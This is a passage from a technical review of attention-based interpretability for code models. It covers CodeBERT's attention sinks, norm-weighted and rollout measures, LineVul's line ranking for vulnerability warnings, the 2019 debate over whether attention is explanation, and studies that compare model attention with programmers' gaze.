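The 30–45% figure for identifiers needs a baseline. If 40 of a program's 100 tokens are identifiers, even attention would give them 40%. Sharma and Fard mention frequency as a possible explanation, but they don't report what share of the tokens were identifiers, so the figure could be higher or lower than even attention would give.

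They also tested whether identifiers help detect code clones, which are pieces of code that do the same thing. A classifier normally receives the vector at the start marker, but they gave it an attention-weighted sum of the identifiers' vectors instead. In layer 1, this raised the F1 score about sevenfold, to 0.85, but at the model's final output the gain was only 4%, to 0.88. For CodeBERT, the score rose from 0.63 to 0.76. So the vectors at identifiers contain useful information about the program. The results don't show that attention selected the most useful identifiers, because they didn't compare the weighted sum with an unweighted one.

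Not all code models give markers low attention. *Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023; a different Sharma) found that markers in CodeBERT received more attention on average than any other kind of token, for both Java and Python. CodeBERT was also trained on natural-language descriptions and six programming languages, with a different training task. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

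### Does attention to the first token indicate confidence?

If weight on the first token means that a head is inactive, it might reveal something about how a model completes code. In *Cross-lingual Performance of CodeGPT on the Code Completion Task*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kuo (2023) measured the "null attention ratio", the share of tokens that give the first token a weight of at least 0.9. In CodeGPT, a decoder with 12 layers of 12 heads, this ratio was higher in the deeper layers for all six programming languages.

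To measure confidence, Kuo used a tuned lens, which is trained to turn the vector at each layer into a guess at the next token. A prediction counts as more confident the earlier the model's final answer appears. The table compares null attention in layers 6 to 12 for tokens that the model often predicted from the first layer on, either correctly or incorrectly (all figures in percent).

| | Completion accuracy | Null attention, confident and right | Null attention, confident and wrong |
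|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 69.2 | 9.5 | 11.0 |
| Python | 68.2 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| Go | 67.9 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Julia | 65.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| C++ | 64.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Kotlin | 58.3 | 8.6 | 6.9 |

Kuo reports a positive correlation between null attention and confidence but does not claim that one causes the other. The evidence for the correlation is itself weak. Part of it is a comparison of only six languages. Java, Python, Go and C++ had the most null attention, but CodeGPT is slightly less accurate in C++ than in Julia. The other part is that null attention varied more between layers for confident predictions. However, the figures for each confidently predicted token came from three files, while those for ordinary predictions were averages over 60. Small samples vary more, so this could explain much of the difference.

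A programmer also can't use the table to tell a good completion from a bad one. Null attention was higher for wrong predictions in three languages and for right ones in the other three, and the differences were small compared with the variation between layers.

### Weight times vector size

To take the value vectors into account, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure a token's contribution by the length, or norm, of the vector that the head actually adds:

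$$\lVert \alpha f(x)\rVert,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

Here α is the attention weight and x is the token's current vector. W^V and b^V produce the value vector, which W^O converts into the form that the head adds to the residual stream. For a head that processes the colon in `if exit_code:`, the numbers might be:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
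| `exit_code` | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| `if` | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

On a heatmap, the start marker would be by far the brightest cell in this row, but the vector from `exit_code` is more than seven times as long as the one from the start marker.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this cancellation in BERT. A separator's transformed vector tended to be smaller when its weight was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). The separator's contribution was small despite its large weights, which supports the no-op reading more directly than the small gradients do. BERT also appeared to reduce the contribution of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but their weights showed almost no such trend.

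A large norm shows that a head adds a large vector from a token, but the model's answer may not depend on that vector. Another long vector pointing in the opposite direction can cancel it out, or it may point in a direction that no later layer uses.

Different weights can produce the same output. If three tokens have the single-number values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give 1. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proves that when an input has more tokens than a head's vectors have entries, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. CodeBERT's heads use vectors of 64 entries, so this applies to any program longer than a few lines. The queries and keys still determine which of these sets the head computes.

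### Norms in CodeBERT

Saad and Sharma applied the norm measure to CodeBERT, using 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. In both languages, the markers contributed less than identifiers and punctuation, despite having high attention weights. The weights and norms followed different trends across the layers. For Python keywords, for example, the attention weight fell between layers 1 and 2 and then stayed about level, while the norm rose from layer 1 to layer 3.

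They then repeated, for Python only, Wan and colleagues' count of how many strong links join siblings in the syntax tree. The table shows the percentage for the best head in each of several layers.

| Layer | Attention weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 76.7 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 63.9 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| 12 | 37.4 | 48.1 |

In layer 1, agreement was 2.6 times as high with norms as with weights. The results for layer 10 are unclear because the paper gives two pairs of figures for it, one favouring the norms (59.5% against 57%) and the other favouring the weights (67.8% against 66.6%). One pair presumably belongs to another layer, perhaps layer 11, where Wan and colleagues found their best head at 67.25%.

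The norms generally do better, and their best match is near the start of the network instead of near the end. So which layers follow the syntax tree depends partly on what one measures. But the size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Saad and Sharma rescaled the norms to between 0 and 1 and describe a cut-off of 0.3 for the count. At most three attention weights per row can pass that cut-off, but rescaled norms have no such limit. A fair comparison would select the same number of links from each map, and Saad and Sharma don't report how many passed. They also don't mention leaving out the markers, as Wan and colleagues did. If the markers stayed in, heavy weights on them counted as errors, and the norms may have scored better largely because they give these sinks smaller values.

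### A position is not its token

Even a correct measure of what a head takes from a position doesn't show which tokens the information came from. In the first layer, the vector at `exit_code` contains little more than that token and its place in the text. Each attention layer then adds information from other positions. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found that input tokens mix heavily, although the vectors keep some of the original token's identity. A heatmap of layer 10 still labels its columns with the original tokens, so readers may assume that each column represents only the token in its label.

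*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) showed the effect in a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". To see how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the model's prediction. The rank correlation between attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in layer 1, slightly below zero in layers 3 and 4, and 0.29 in the last layer.

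Their repair, attention rollout, follows the weights back through all the layers to the input. They first average the heads of each layer, then account for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward:

$$A_l=0.5\,W_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R_l=A_lR_{l-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

W_l is the averaged attention map of layer l, and I is the identity matrix, which links each position only to itself. R_l estimates how much of each input token is present at each position after layer l.

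In a hypothetical example using the first three tokens of `x = 1 + 2`, `=` gives 0.8 of its layer 1 attention to `x` and 0.2 to itself, while `x` and `1` attend only to themselves. In layer 2, `1` gives 0.9 to `=` and 0.1 to itself. Rollout halves these weights and adds 0.5 for the token itself, so the row for `=` in layer 1 becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the row for `1` in layer 2 becomes (0, 0.45, 0.55). The rollout from `1` to `x` is then 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, even though `1` never attended to `x` directly.

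In the verb model, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as capacities of pipes, reached 0.70. The improvement was much smaller in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that Abnar and Zuidema tested on classifying texts as positive or negative. There, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout can clearly help, but its success on one small model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

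Rollout also leaves out much of the computation. It doesn't account for the size of the value vectors or for anything the feed-forward layers do, except that it assumes they mix the heads. It attributes half of each layer's output to the residual stream, regardless of the real proportion. Because it starts by averaging the heads, it also has the drawbacks of any averaged map.

Sinks make this worse in decoders. Suppose every token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token in each layer of a 12-layer model. Rollout halves this to 0.4, so 0.6 remains with other tokens after one layer and 0.6¹², or about 0.002, after twelve. Rollout would attribute 99.8% of the final vector to the first token, even if that token's value vectors were almost zero. Abnar and Zuidema designed and tested rollout on encoders, and they warn that it would favour early tokens in a decoder unless it is corrected for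 the causal mask.

*AtMan* (2023) nevertheless tried an adapted version of rollout on generative models, to find the words in a passage that support the answer to a question. Rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method, which changes attention scores and measures the effect on the output. Although this comparison comes from the paper that proposed the better-scoring method, it points to a real weakness in rollout, which does not use the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) makes a narrower claim for rollout. It uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, and does not claim that this describes how the model's internal vectors change.

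## LineVul: attention scores offered as the reason for a vulnerability warning

When a vulnerability detector flags a whole function, a programmer still has to search it line by line for the fault. In *LineVul*, Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) used CodeBERT's attention to narrow the search. Their tool classifies a C or C++ function as vulnerable or clean, then ranks its lines by attention. They offer the ranking both as a guide to the fault and as an explanation of the warning. These uses need different evidence, because a ranking can lead a programmer to the right line even if the classification was based on something else.

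### From a function to a ranked list of lines

Fu and Tantithamthavorn trained CodeBERT further on BigVul, a collection of 188,636 functions from 348 open-source projects. About 5.7% of the functions are vulnerable, and the labels also mark which lines are at fault. The training used only the label of the whole function. The finished tool works in five steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the function into at most 512 tokens.
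2. CodeBERT's 12 layers process the tokens.
3. A single linear layer turns the resulting vector into a probability that the function is vulnerable, with 0.5 as the cut-off.
4. If the tool flags the function, it adds up each token's attention weights across the 12 layers.
5. It adds up the token scores within each line and sorts the lines from highest to lowest.

The paper doesn't spell out the direction of the sum in step 4. It must mean the attention that a token receives (a column of the map), because the weights that a token gives out always sum to 1. On average, a token also receives a total of 1 in each map, so long lines have an advantage. Suppose a function contains these four lines, the last of which may copy more than 16 bytes into a 16-byte buffer:

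```
char buf[16];
int n = read_len(src);
log_event(ctx, LOG_INFO, "copying %d bytes from client", n);
memcpy(buf, src, n);
```

In one head, the scores might be as follows, leaving out the marker tokens:

| Line | Tokens | Average attention received per token | Line score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `char buf…` | 7 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| `int n…` | 10 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| `log_event…` | 22 | 1.0 | 22.0 |
| `memcpy…` | 11 | 1.8 | 19.8 |

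The `memcpy` line receives by far the most attention per token, but the harmless logging line ranks first because it is twice as long. Dividing each line's total score by its number of tokens would reverse the order.

The sum also includes weights that may not have affected the prediction. Classifiers like this normally use only the vector at the start marker. If LineVul does too, only one row of each last-layer map affects the prediction, but the line scores for a 300-token function also include the other 299 rows.

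### How well the ranking finds vulnerable lines

On a held-out tenth of BigVul, LineVul classified functions with an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier detector. Fu and Tantithamthavorn also compared attention with five other explanation methods for ranking lines, using the same classifier. The other methods use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, or compare the network's activations with those for a neutral input.

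| | Attention | Five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Functions with a vulnerable line in the top ten | 65% | 52–58% |
| Median number of harmless lines before the first vulnerable one | 1 | 3–4 |
| Vulnerable lines found by reading 1% of the test code | 24% | 13–19% |
| Test code to read to find 20% of the vulnerable lines | 0.75% | 1.06–1.60% |

Attention won on every measure. Cppcheck, a conventional rule-based analyser, put a vulnerable line in the top ten in only 15% of the functions.

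The top-ten figures are hard to judge without a chance level, which the paper doesn't give. BigVul has about four vulnerable lines per vulnerable function, and in the median vulnerable function 7% of the lines are vulnerable. If a function has 60 lines and four are vulnerable, ten lines picked at random include at least one of them 53% of the time. About one in six vulnerable functions has fewer than ten lines, so any ranking succeeds on those. The 65% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the five other methods may have done little better than chance on this measure.

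The median of one harmless line ranked before the first vulnerable one is better evidence, since a random order of the same 60 lines would have a median of nine. In at least half of the functions LineVul correctly flagged, one of the first two lines was vulnerable, but in 35% none of the first ten was.

No one appears to have rerun LineVul's line ranking on a dataset with cleaner labels, so these results are only about BigVul. Cleaner labels could change which lines count as vulnerable. They could also change which functions count in the first two rows of the table, because those rows cover only functions that the tool flagged correctly.

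Later work on the detectors themselves is less favourable. Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, scored lines by attention and by two other methods. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real code. AttnLRP starts from the output and distributes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer. They compared the line scores with the labelled lines using a Jaccard index, which divides the overlap between two sets by everything in either set. Each line counted in proportion to its score. (As printed, their attention formula adds up the weights that each token gives out, which would give every token the same score, so they presumably summed the columns as well.)

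Pintore and colleagues found that harmless lines consistently influenced predictions across several detectors and datasets. In one BigVul function that LineVul correctly flagged, lines 3 and 5 most influenced the prediction, but the vulnerable line was line 4. A ranking that put line 4 third would still succeed on the top-ten measure, but the weight on lines 3 and 5 would lower the Jaccard index.

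But a poor match has two possible causes. The detector may have relied on the wrong lines, or the explanation method may have misidentified the lines the detector relied on. Using three different methods makes the second cause less likely but doesn't rule it out. The same ambiguity applies to the finding that LineVul outperformed the gradient methods. If the detector did rely on harmless lines, a faithful method would rank those lines first and perform worse than a less faithful one that happened to favour vulnerable lines.

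### Attention by kind of token

Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, used attention to explain models that write text or code. They trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, each with a six-layer decoder, to write documentation for functions, fix buggy Java code (refinement), and translate Java into C#. The decoder adds attention maps with a row for each generated token and a column for each input token. The researchers sorted the input tokens into seven categories, calculated the average attention per token in each category, and rescaled the averages to sum to 100.

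The table shows CodeBERT's results in three broader groups. The names group covers the function's name, parameters and local variables. The structure group covers types, keywords and calls to other functions.

| Task | Names | Structure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 42.4 | 51.4 | 6.3 |
| Refinement | 56.5 | 38.0 | 5.6 |
| Documentation, Java | 63.3 | 29.2 | 7.5 |
| Documentation, Python | 68.0 | 23.8 | 8.3 |

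Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues had expected this order because translation depends on structure and documentation depends on names. They conclude that the models mostly learn what they are supposed to. The function's own name stood out most, scoring 39.4 in Java documentation, more than any other category.

These are scores per token, so they don't show where most of the attention went. Multiplying them by the published token counts gives the function's name roughly 7% of the total in Java documentation, while punctuation, constants and other leftovers receive about 47%. The name still gets around four times what it would if attention were spread evenly across tokens. But it also stands near the start of every function, and the researchers didn't check whether the decoder simply attends more to early positions.

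Haji Mohammadkhani and colleagues also looked at inputs that should have been easy but gave poor output. For these inputs, the share of attention on structure was 7 or 8 points lower in translation, the share on names was at most 3 points lower in documentation, and hardly anything changed in refinement. They infer that the models do badly when they fail to attend to the important tokens.

Their own comparison of the two models suggests the opposite. For Python documentation, GraphCodeBERT gave names a larger share of its attention than CodeBERT did (74.6 compared with 68.0), yet it scored far lower on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a reference text (4.2 compared with 19.1). The researchers suspect that unsuitable training settings caused the low score. Whatever the cause, a model can give names plenty of attention and still write poor documentation.

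The result for function names is plausible, because people also rely on names to understand code. One could test whether it is faithful by replacing an informative name with a meaningless one, or reducing the attention to it, and checking whether the documentation changes. The study ran neither test, although it suggests amplifying attention to chosen categories as future work.

### Different weights, same prediction

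Researchers had already argued about such explanations in 2019, mostly for models that process English. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight, and the weighted sum of the vectors determines the prediction. Each text therefore has one row of weights, whereas CodeBERT produces 144 full attention maps.

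Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance: its gradient and the change in output after deleting it. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.14. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that recurrent layers lower the correlation because they mix information from the whole text into the vector for each word.

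They then shuffled each text's weights 100 times while keeping the word vectors fixed. In many cases the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally received a large weight. Finally, they searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For a single alternative and a yes-or-no classifier, the search amounts to:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y(\hat\alpha)|\le 0.01$$

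α̂ is the original set of weights, α̃ is the alternative set, and ŷ is the predicted probability. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. The search often came close to this maximum. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive with either set. Jain and Wallace argue that a heatmap highlighting "waste" is therefore a misleading explanation of the prediction.

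One exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few specific words gave the diagnosis away. "Attention is not Explanation" also cautions that gradients and deletion are not a ground truth, so a low correlation with them doesn't prove that attention is the measure at fault.

### Deleting the heaviest inputs

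Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating. To delete an input, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, so that the resulting vector didn't become unusually small.

Deleting the input with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than deleting a random one, but in the great majority of cases it did not change the decision. That alone doesn't discredit attention weights as an explanation, because inputs can be redundant. If three sentences in a question are all about sport, the model can still choose the right topic after any one of them is deleted.

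Serrano and Smith therefore deleted inputs from the top of the ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few deletions. Ranking by attention required fewer than a random order but often more than ranking by gradients. In 10 of the 16 models whose word vectors included information from surrounding words, the gradient ranking required fewer deletions than attention for more than half of the texts. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance and should not serve as a justification.

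This result is the opposite of LineVul's, where attention beat the gradient methods. The difference in measures matters as much as the difference in models. Serrano and Smith counted how many inputs they had to remove to change the model's decision, while Fu and Tantithamthavorn counted how often the top-ranked lines matched labels that the model was never given.

### Training a whole model to mislead

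Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had too much freedom in choosing alternative attention weights. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and a yes-or-no classifier reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same number. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text and bypassed the part of the model that computes the weights, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce those alternatives.

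Wiegreffe and Pinter started with a simpler check, training the models with equal attention weights for all words. On news articles, the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones. Changing the weights should have little effect when learning them helps so little, so they dropped the two news datasets. Learned weights made more difference on the diabetes data, raising F1 from 0.706 to 0.775.

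They then trained a misleading model for each remaining dataset. It had to imitate an ordinary model's predictions on every text while giving different weights:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\parallel\alpha_b)$$

The subscripts a and b stand for the misleading and the ordinary model. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how much the KL term counts. Training minimizes the total, which favors similar predictions and different weights.

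This was harder than altering the weights for one text at a time, but still possible. On the film reviews, one misleading model reached a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the ordinary model. On the diabetes data, a model with a similar JSD of 0.646 had an F1 score of 0.690, down from 0.775.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights contain useful information about the words. They gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word without its context. The table shows the classifier's F1 scores.

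| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Misleading recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary model's weights always helped the simple classifier more than equal weights or weights it learned itself, so they do identify informative words. The misleading weights helped much less, except on anaemia.

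But the last column also supports Jain and Wallace. The misleading model classified film reviews as well as the ordinary one did, even though its attention weights hurt the simple classifier's performance. Someone who saw only the model's accuracy and heatmaps could not tell that the heatmaps were a poor guide to which words mattered.

The two sides disagree mainly about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace want the highlighted words to be responsible for the prediction, so if a very different heatmap can produce the same prediction, they count that against the first heatmap. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as one possible explanation among several and think people can judge whether it is plausible. They accept that, because misleading models exist, anyone looking for a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

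### From recurrent classifiers to code models

Fu and Tantithamthavorn cite both sides of the debate over attention as an explanation and consider their use of attention consistent with Wiegreffe and Pinter's position, but they did not run any of the checks that Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed. Results from recurrent networks also don't necessarily apply to LineVul's transformer, whether they support or undermine attention as an explanation.

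Attention may matter more in CodeBERT because, in a transformer, it is the only part that moves information between tokens. A recurrent network has already moved information between words before its attention layer, which may be why equal weights did so little harm. Shuffling all the attention weights in CodeBERT would probably ruin its predictions, but this would only show that the model needs attention, not that LineVul's line scores identify what a particular warning depended on. A 300-token function has almost 13 million attention weights, which LineVul compresses into one number per line. Weights in later layers can also be a poor guide to which input tokens mattered, as Abnar and Zuidema's experiment showed.

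A faithfulness test for LineVul could use two criteria that Kadem and Zheng describe: removing the parts that an explanation marks as important should change the result, and removing the rest should not. The test would delete the top-ranked lines from a flagged function and check whether the warning disappears, then keep only those lines and check whether it remains. For comparison, the same test should be run on the top lines from gradient methods and on random lines of similar length. No such test appears to have been published for LineVul, and Pintore and colleagues' index measures agreement with the labels instead.

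Even this test would leave some doubt, because deleting lines may produce code that doesn't compile, and CodeBERT may respond to the broken code instead of the missing line. Serrano and Smith avoided a similar problem by deleting inputs at their model's single attention layer and rescaling the remaining weights, but CodeBERT has 12 attention layers, and a change in one affects the maps in all later ones.

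Suppose LineVul has learned to flag functions that use a certain project's naming style, and its attention also tends to fall on calls such as `memcpy`. If a flagged function really is vulnerable, ranking its lines by attention may still save the programmer time. If the function is safe, the ranking highlights the same `memcpy` call and makes the false alarm look well founded, without showing the naming style that caused it.

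## Comparing model attention with programmers' eyes

Fu and Tantithamthavorn judged LineVul's attention by whether it fell on lines already labelled as faulty. Other groups have recorded where programmers look when reading code and compared this with the attention of a model doing the same task. If the two agreed, programmers could understand a model by analogy with themselves. The agreement ranges from moderate to none, depending on the task and how researchers measure the model's attention. Even close agreement would mainly make an attention map plausible, because people tend to be convinced by explanations that resemble their own thinking.

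### Words to copy

In *Thinking Like a Developer?* (Paltenghi and Pradel, 2021), 91 participants chose names for Java methods after seeing only the code inside them. A web page blurred the code except for a few tokens around the mouse or cursor, and the study measured human attention by how long each token stayed visible. A convolutional network, which scans short stretches of text, and a small transformer did the same task.

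Both models had regular attention and copy attention, which selects words from the code for reuse in the output. In slides for a talk on the study, Pradel and Paltenghi (2023) give the rank correlations with human attention. A correlation of 1 means the same order of importance, and 0 means no relation.

| | All methods | Methods the model named fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
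| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Copy attention probably matches human attention because it is used for almost the same task, finding words in the code that would make a good name. Regular attention also supports the rest of the model's computation. Decoders such as CodeGen have no separate copy attention, so the finding that copy attention matches human attention doesn't apply to them.

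Paltenghi and Pradel take the higher correlations in the last column as a reason to build models that imitate people more closely, but methods that are easy to name could produce the same pattern. If `status` occurs five times in a method, people and models will probably both focus on it and both find a good name.

Bug fixing shows more clearly that a model's attention can resemble developers' attention even when the model performs badly. *Where to Look When Repairing Code?* (Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel, 2023) compared 27 developers with two models on repairing 16 Java bugs, where the developers and models were told which line was wrong. The models' attention correlated with the developers' at 0.35 and 0.44, compared with 0.56 between developers. Yet the developers succeeded in 67.3% of their attempts, while fewer than 3% of the models' patches were correct. The two models also distributed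 their attention in nearly opposite ways, with SequenceR putting 67.1% on the faulty line and Recoder putting 87.3% on the surrounding code. A moderate correlation with developers' attention therefore reveals little about a model's strategy.

### Questions about unfamiliar code

In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) used an eye tracker and an ordinary code editor instead of the blurred page. They recorded 92 sessions in which 25 developers answered questions about code, such as whether two threads could deadlock or what would happen without a certain function call. There were 45 tasks, made from five programs, each written in Python, C++ and C#, with three questions per program.

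Three decoders received the same files and generated their own answers. For each pair of tokens, the researchers took the largest attention weight across all layers and heads. They then scored each token by the average weight it received from later tokens.

| | Correlation with developers | Answers at least partly correct |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen (16 billion parameters) | +0.23 | 39.3% |
| InCoder (6 billion) | +0.20 | 37.7% |
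| GPT-J (6 billion) | +0.04 | 36.3% |

The paper also gives CodeGen's correlation as +0.22. GPT-J learned mostly from ordinary text and the other two from code. Training data seems to matter more than size, since InCoder and GPT-J are equally large. But a correlation of +0.23 is weak, with one ranking accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the other. GPT-J also answered almost as well as CodeGen, despite hardly any agreement with developers. InCoder was the only model whose agreement with developers was significantly higher when model and developer were both right than when both were wrong.

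### How follow-up attention works

A single score per token also ignores the order in which people read. Paltenghi and colleagues therefore asked which line a developer would look at next, given the token they were looking at now. Their method, follow-up attention, looks for tokens that attract attention from the same places in successive layers:

1. Add up the maps of all heads in each layer.
2. For a token i, take its column in one layer's map, which contains the weights that later tokens give it.
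3. Take the column of another token j in the next layer, and keep only the entries from tokens that come after both i and j.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two columns, which is highest when they have the same proportions.
5. Add up the results for all pairs of neighbouring layers, then add up the tokens in each line.

With f for a column and z for the layer, the score for a jump from i to j is:

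$$S_{i\to j}=\sum_{z=1}^{L-1}\frac{f_i^{(z)}\cdot f_j^{(z+1)}}{\lVert f_i^{(z)}\rVert\,\lVert f_j^{(z+1)}\rVert}$$

(This order of layers follows the paper's stated motivation, although one sentence in it reverses them.) Suppose a developer is looking at `limit`, and three later tokens give these weights:

| | First later token | Second | Third | Similarity to `limit` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `limit`, layer 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
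| `total`, layer 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| `print`, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The method would suggest the line with `total` even if `limit` and `total` never attend to each other. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the weights, so an attention sink doesn't benefit from its large summed weight. But a sink can still score well, because a column of three equal weights has a similarity of 0.85 to `limit`.

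To build the comparison from the eye-tracking data, the researchers gave a jump in gaze more weight if the second look followed quickly and lasted long. They also corrected for distance, because developers mostly move to nearby code.

Follow-up attention scored 47%, compared with 42.3% for predictions from another developer's session. These scores measure the overlap between two lists of three lines, although the abstract describes them as accuracy in predicting the next line. On average, follow-up attention shared 1.4 of its three lines with the developer's list, and another developer shared 1.3. But by rank correlation over all lines, developers agreed more with each other (+0.56) than with follow-up attention (+0.49). A single developer's session is also a noisy predictor, so a baseline that pooled several sessions might have scored higher than 42.3%.

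When Paltenghi and colleagues tested the layers separately, the first layers alone gave significant agreement with programmers, and they suggest that even the token vectors before the first layer may be enough. Raw attention from the first layer, mirrored so that it also linked tokens to later ones, already matched the 42.3% baseline. By that layer, the model has done very little of the processing needed to answer a question about deadlocks. Follow-up attention therefore seems to detect which parts of a file are related, which is useful but doesn't show how CodeGen reached its answer.

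### Which method comes closest to people?

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve ways of measuring what a model focuses on when it writes code from a description. The study tested five open models and GPT-4. For the human comparison, two programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 task descriptions, about 7 words out of 30 in each. The study did not use gaze data.

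The table shows results for four of the methods, averaged over the open models. BERT masking replaces one word at a time with a substitute chosen by BERT and measures how much the generated code changes. SHAP removes combinations of words and estimates each word's share of the effect. The first number in each cell is the F1 score in percent, and the second is Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and equals 1 when it is perfect.

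| | Top 5 words | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7 / 0.27 | 51.4 / 0.26 | 52.1 / 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | 38.3 / 0.22 | 47.9 / 0.31 | 49.2 / 0.24 |
| Attention, last layer | 30.9 / 0.10 | 47.2 / 0.27 | 51.4 / 0.24 |
| SHAP | 30.6 / 0.11 | 41.5 / 0.18 | 48.0 / 0.16 |

The gradient and attention rows use scores from the stage when the model writes code. BERT masking matched people most closely overall, although gradients had a higher alpha for the top ten words. Attention weights did poorly on the top five, the strictest test. Kou and colleagues suspect this is because attention weights leave out the feed-forward layers.

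GPT-4 solved 67% of the tasks, by far the most, but had the lowest agreement with people under BERT masking (an alpha of 0.04 for the top five words). Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a different way of reasoning. This conclusion depends heavily on the method, because under SHAP GPT-4 had the highest F1 score of the six models for both the top five and the top ten words, by a small margin. The highest alpha in their results, 0.48, came from the last-layer attention of CodeParrot, which solved only 3.58% of the tasks.

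Kou and colleagues also judged that attention patterns could explain 57 of 211 incorrect programs. In 25 of these, however, the model had focused on the right word and misinterpreted it. CodeGen, for example, focused on "bell" in a request for the nth Bell number and then wrote a function for factorials. In the other 32, the model seems to have made the mistake because it neglected a word, but the researchers did not test whether changing its attention would fix the program.

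Twenty-two students compared three of the methods on CodeGen and preferred SHAP. On a seven-point scale, they rated its match with their own attention at 5.13, compared with 4.59 for gradients and 3.62 for attention weights. But on the labelled words, CodeGen's F1 score for the top ten was 41.1% with SHAP and 49.2% with gradients. So the explanation people find most convincing need not be the one that best matches the words other people marked.

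SHAP also gave a negative result with real gaze data. Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, compared six models with 27 programmers who summarised 68 Java methods. For any pairing of a model with a measure of gaze, at most 22% of the methods showed a significant correlation, and many of those correlations were negative. The models agreed much better with each other, with significant correlations averaging 0.55 to 0.76. Closer alignment with the programmers was not associated with better summaries. Li and colleagues conclude that either SHAP is a poor measure of a model's focus or models reason about code differently from people, and their data can't show which.

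### Training attention to imitate gaze

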